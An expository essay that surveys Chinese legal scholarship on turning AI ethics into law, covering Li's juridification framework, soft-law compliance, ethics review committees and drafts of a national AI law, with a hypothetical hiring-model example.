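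Judges in Shenzhen decide the result themselves, so using a language model doesn't correct the biases that Liu and Li studied, even though sympathy doesn't sway the model. A judge moved by sympathy can decide the case and then have the model write a formal, rule-based opinion for it. Because the model writes fluent legal language, the judge's motive may be harder to detect.

A court could instead have a model produce its own answer from a file without irrelevant personal details, then require the judge to explain any disagreement. This might expose some biases, although a judge could also follow the model's answer too readily. Meng and Liu's guidelines prohibit suggested rulings, so an agent could not offer this second opinion. The rule protects the judge's authority over the case but removes one way of checking the judge.

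## The 2024 article on the legal nature of AI ethics

Li published *人工智能伦理的法律性质* in the *Peking University Law Journal* (中外法学) in 2024. It is about the gap between moral principles for AI, such as fairness and transparency, and rules that a company can follow. Li wants to turn the principles into compliance practices that are operable, predictable and calculable. On an ordinary reading, this means engineers should know what to do, and the company should be able to predict how an authority will judge its work and estimate what compliance will cost.

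Li thinks this requires an account of the legal nature of AI ethics, meaning how a legal system evaluates and incorporates ethical rules. He builds this account from two older ideas in the sociology of law, "juridification" and "the nature of the thing". A key project of China's National Social Science Fund supported the article. The project's number, 22AFX003, suggests that it was awarded in 2022, so the research probably began about two years before publication.

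### Why Li speaks of "juridification"

Juridification (法化) is the process by which the legal system adopts outside norms and makes them work as law. Suppose fish merchants have long expected buyers to complain about bad fish on the day of the sale. When a court first holds a buyer to that custom, the custom becomes more definite, because the court has to settle questions the merchants may never have discussed, such as who must prove when the buyer complained.

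Li prefers this term to "legalization" (法治化) and "standardization" (规范化), which he thinks writers have stretched too far to be useful for practical questions. Other Chinese work supports his view, because it uses "legalization" in such different senses that a company couldn't tell from the word alone whether to expect a penalty or a committee. Cai Lin (2024), in *算法科技伦理法制化的逻辑证成与建构进路*, argues that the ethics of algorithms binds companies too weakly and that legalization would give it more external force. For Zhao Peng and Xie Yaowen (2022), in *科技治理的伦理之维及其法治化路径*, legalization includes organized ethical discussion, several levels of conduct rules, and self-regulation under state supervision.

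Habermas used *Verrechtlichung*, the German equivalent of "juridification," partly to warn about law spreading into schools and family life. Li uses the concept as a tool of analysis. The English version of his abstract translates 法化 as "legalization" in one place.

### Three existing routes into law

Li identifies three ways the ethics of science and technology already enters law, and links each to a school of moral philosophy. A hypothetical company that sells a model for ranking job applicants can illustrate all three.

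Deontologists, who judge actions by duties as well as results, often argue for new rights. Li's example is personality rights, which in Chinese law protect interests such as privacy and reputation. A new right might let applicants learn that a model had ranked them and ask a person to reconsider. The company would then know who it owed the duty to. But an applicant who never hears back may not suspect anything went wrong, so the right helps little unless the company also has to inform her.

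Consequentialists judge rules by their results. According to Li, they favour new regulatory tools and soft law, meaning guidelines and standards that carry no legal penalty. For example, a regulator could publish a method for testing hiring models, let a few companies try it, and revise it if it missed obvious discrimination. This is quicker than changing a statute, but companies can ignore the guidance.

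Virtue ethicists are concerned with character and good practice, and Li associates them with the route of community ethics, such as the ethics of a profession. For example, developers of hiring models might adopt a code against releasing any model they haven't tested for bias. This is close to the self-governing profession in Li's early work on lawyers, although a bar association can stop someone from practising, while a software developer usually needs no licence.

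An experiment gives some reason to doubt that a code of ethics is enough. *论软法的实施机制* ("On the implementation mechanisms of soft law") (Shen Kui, 2024) describes how researchers at North Carolina State University gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions. They told some participants to use the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing, and did not show it to the others. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. The experiment tested the effect of reading a code, but not the effect of years of ethics training in a profession that can expel its members.

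Li's pairings describe what each school commonly favours, but they aren't strict. For instance, a consequentialist can support a right because it prevents harm. The routes also combine in practice. Lin Huanmin (2024), in *论人工智能立法的基本路径* ("On the basic path of AI legislation"), wants an AI law to create new rights for people affected by AI and to let regulators experiment through "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under supervision. He also wants developers to build ethics into their research.

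### The nature of the thing

The routes are ways for an ethical rule to enter law, but they don't determine which rules suit AI. To decide that, Li uses the nature of the thing (事物本质), the idea in legal theory that the features of a practice limit which rules can sensibly govern it. For example, because fish spoils, a law that gave buyers a month to complain would be unworkable for the fish trade, though the same period might be reasonable for furniture.

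Li suggests that lawmakers and "legal discoverers" (法律发现者) use this idea when trying to derive ethical requirements from the features of AI and its industry. The second term appears to refer to people who find a rule in the facts before them, as a judge might when no statute fits. Li compares AI with biomedicine, where ethics committees are well established, to identify three constraints on how AI ethics can become law.

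#### Building a rule into the system

The moral rules have to be technically embeddable, meaning that developers can build them into the system. In a drug trial, the consent rule depends on a doctor explaining the risks and asking for consent each time. A hiring company, by contrast, can have its software withhold a ranking of applicants until the model passes a fairness test.

Someone must first define "fairness" as a quantity. Suppose 600 applicants under 35 and 400 older ones compete for 100 interviews. The job requires a recently introduced certificate, which 150 of the younger applicants and 50 of the older ones hold. The model selects only people with the certificate.

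| Meaning of fairness | Younger applicants invited | Older applicants invited | Share of certificate holders invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same interview rate for each age group | 60 of 600 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 40% of younger, 80% of older |
| Same chance for every certificate holder | 75 of 600 (12.5%) | 25 of 400 (6.25%) | 50% of each |

The software can enforce either meaning but can't satisfy both with these applicants. A rule embedded in software therefore works only after someone has made the moral choice. If the law leaves that choice to the company, its engineers will in effect decide what fairness requires.

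#### Context

Li also thinks AI ethics depends more on context than biomedical ethics does, though medicine isn't uniform either. A hiring model that suggests extra candidates to a recruiter does less harm when it errs than one that rejects people automatically. An age difference may also need a different explanation for heavy manual work than for accounting.

This constraint conflicts with embedding. If the company sells one model to fifty employers with a fairness threshold built into the software, they all have to use the same judgment about what is fair. The company could let employers adjust the threshold, but then it would have to stop them from choosing whatever setting lets their preferred candidates through.

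#### Procedure

Finally, ethical procedures for AI depend on the technical process. A committee that reviews a drug trial can read a fixed plan before the first patient takes part. The hiring company may retrain its model every month, so approval before release says little about the version an applicant meets a year later. A review that followed the work might include these checks:

| Stage | Check on the hiring model |
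|---|---|
| Design | Choose the meaning of fairness and record why |
| Data collection | Look for past hiring decisions that favoured younger people |
| Testing | Compare interview rates by age and by qualification |
| Release | Confirm that a recruiter can overrule the ranking |
| Use | Repeat the comparison after each update |

### Can facts about a technology create duties?

Since David Hume, philosophers have doubted that facts alone can prove what people ought to do. The objection applies to Li's plan if he means that lawmakers can derive duties from facts about the technology alone. A hiring model can record every ranking it makes, but it doesn't follow that the company must keep those records. That conclusion also requires a value judgment, such as that people should be able to challenge decisions that affect their livelihood.

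The German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch thought the nature of the thing could soften the divide between "is" and "ought" without removing it. Li's three constraints fit this modest view. A lawmaker who already values fairness can use them to see which fairness rules could work and to rule out some that couldn't. Li makes a stronger claim when he writes of deriving ethical requirements from the features of AI, but he calls the results "constraining" elements, and the constraints alone don't establish a duty to be fair.

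Even the modest view is difficult to apply to AI, because companies design their own models, whereas fish spoils regardless of what merchants want. A company that builds a hiring model nobody can explain can claim that explanation is contrary to the nature of the technology. Li also includes the features of the industry, one of which is pressure to release products quickly. A lawmaker who treats that pressure as part of the nature of AI could end up writing law that suits the companies. The lawmaker would have to distinguish the technology's limits from its makers' choices.

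### Why companies don't follow the rules

A workable rule may still have no effect. Shen, a law professor at Peking University, describes an "effect deficit" (实效赤字) in AI ethics, in which organizations put a great deal of effort into writing rules but get little compliance. By 2020 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had collected more than 160 sets of guidelines, only 10 of which had any enforcement mechanism.

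Li's constraints could help with some of the causes Shen lists, such as vague and overlapping guidelines. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena identified eleven principles in a study of 84 documents. None of the principles appeared in every document, and the same word often meant different things in different documents. Shen points to more specific work that has had some success. Timnit Gebru and colleagues designed standard datasheets for describing what a training dataset contains, how its makers collected it and what they intended it for. Microsoft, Google and IBM began trying them internally. The hiring company could learn from such a datasheet that its data came from an employer who rarely hired older people. Li's idea of embedding calls for practical steps like this.

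Other causes concern motive, and better drafting won't remove them. Compliance takes money and time, and a company that skips it can reach the market first. Governments and companies also tend to describe AI's advance as inevitable, which limits ethics to dealing with the consequences. Shen compares ethics in this role to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aircraft, an image he borrows from the sociologist Ulrich Beck. He also describes a compliance paradox, in which developers need large amounts of data to build privacy protections and may have violated privacy to collect it. The hiring company would face a milder version, since it can't test for age bias without knowing applicants' ages.

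Shen still defends soft law, arguing that legislators can't keep pace with AI, that one statute can't easily fit so many different uses, and that voluntary rules let companies and governments experiment together. To encourage compliance, he proposes supporting the rules with organizational arrangements, outside pressure, incentives, technical methods, benchmarks and links to binding law. For example, a large customer's refusal to buy an untested model might influence the hiring company more than another statement of principles would.

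Shen treats AI ethics rules as soft law from the start and asks what makes people obey them, while Li treats soft law as one of several ways an ethical rule can enter the legal system. Their proposals fit together reasonably well, because Li's constraints help make a duty clear enough to follow and Shen's mechanisms give a company a reason to follow it. Li's approach looks incomplete without something like Shen's mechanisms, since a company can predict the cost of a duty precisely and still decide to ignore it.

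### Ethics review as a formality

Li hopes to make several practices workable, including ethics review, in which a committee checks a project against ethical rules. Zhao Jingwu (2025), in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, finds that ethics review in China is often an empty formality. He attributes this to confusion about its purpose, which leaves its scope, standards and procedure unclear.

Zhao sees the review as a judgment on whether a technological activity is reasonable. It rests on social ethics that nobody can be forced to follow, so he doesn't treat its result as a finding that a company has broken the law. Authorities would consider the result alongside a safety risk assessment when deciding whether to take particular measures. He would require review committees only in organizations that work in sensitive fields. The review itself would apply to new uses of AI, activities with serious and unusual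 ethical risks, and powerful technology companies that act as gatekeepers.

Under this scheme, the invented company might escape review if regulators saw ranking applicants as an established and fairly ordinary use. Li's emphasis on context could lead to closer scrutiny, because the same ranking method may be harmless in one workplace and exclude people in another. Zhao's narrower approach would leave committees with fewer projects and perhaps more time for each. Reviewing every technical stage could easily turn one form into five, worsening the problem he describes. Li's third constraint is useful only if reviewers can change the project at the stage they are reviewing.

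### Chinese rules on ethics review

In September 2023, ten Chinese ministries issued general trial measures on ethics review in science and technology. Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024) explain in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* that the measures require review in many fields and make the organizations doing the work responsible for that review. Activities with greater ethical risks go on a list, and outside experts review them a second time. People who don't belong to an institution can ask a committee to review their work.

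Another set of measures deals specifically with AI. *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (*Xinmin Evening News*, 2025) discusses a version of them that may not be final. In that version, Article 9 makes universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies responsible for managing the ethics of their own AI work. Those with the means should set up an AI ethics committee that includes experts in technology, ethics and law. The committee guides risk assessments, follows projects from beginning to end and trains staff.

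Article 15 requires reviewers to focus on five matters: fairness, control and trustworthiness, transparency and explainability, traceable responsibility, and the qualifications of the people involved. It covers the completeness and diversity of data, the design of the model, and monitoring of the running system. Organizations must also keep logs so they can trace a fault to a stage and identify who was responsible.

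These provisions resemble Li's constraints on embedding and procedure, although this doesn't show that he influenced them. The hiring company would have to examine its data, keep records and continue to monitor its model after release. It would still have to decide which kind of fairness to use. A small company could also cite the phrase "with the means to do so" (有条件的) to argue that it needn't form a committee. Zhao's test depends on how sensitive the work is, which seems a better guide to the danger than the company's means, since a small company can sell a hiring model to very large employers.

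### Progress towards a national AI law

China has no comprehensive AI law. The National People's Congress included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Scholars have written their own drafts. One led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create a dedicated regulator and require licences for high-risk AI activities. Another, from China University of Political Science and Law, would regulate AI according to risk, with stricter rules for advanced systems.

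In June 2025, representatives of the National People's Congress proposed a law that would include a structure for assessing AI's ethical impact, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Jiang (2025) reports in *Senior officials call for legal 'red lines' in AI development* that senior officials at a conference in Wuzhen that November called for precise legal "red lines" together with ethics guidelines and technical standards. A law of this kind would keep ethics guidelines separate from legal rules, so lawmakers would still need to answer Li's question about when a guideline becomes a duty.

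Scholars disagree about how closely law and ethics should work together. In *人工智能伦理治理与人工智能法治的对齐*, Wang Shao proposes aligning them from the design stage, when the law should tolerate some errors so that the technology can develop. Once the technology is in use, ethics and law would jointly control its risks, and penalties after a failure would be proportionate. The hiring company could then receive some leniency for a flaw it found in testing, but less for one it knew about and left in place.

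A June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* ("AI legislation in China: from preventing risk to seeking fit"), criticizes lawmaking that starts from a list of dangers. It attributes many AI risks to a mismatch between what a system has the power to do and how intelligent it is, and argues that regulation should match both to the task. This is similar to Li's attention to context, but the essay also discusses public fears that AI will escape human control. Li's abstract is about ethical compliance and doesn't discuss that danger.
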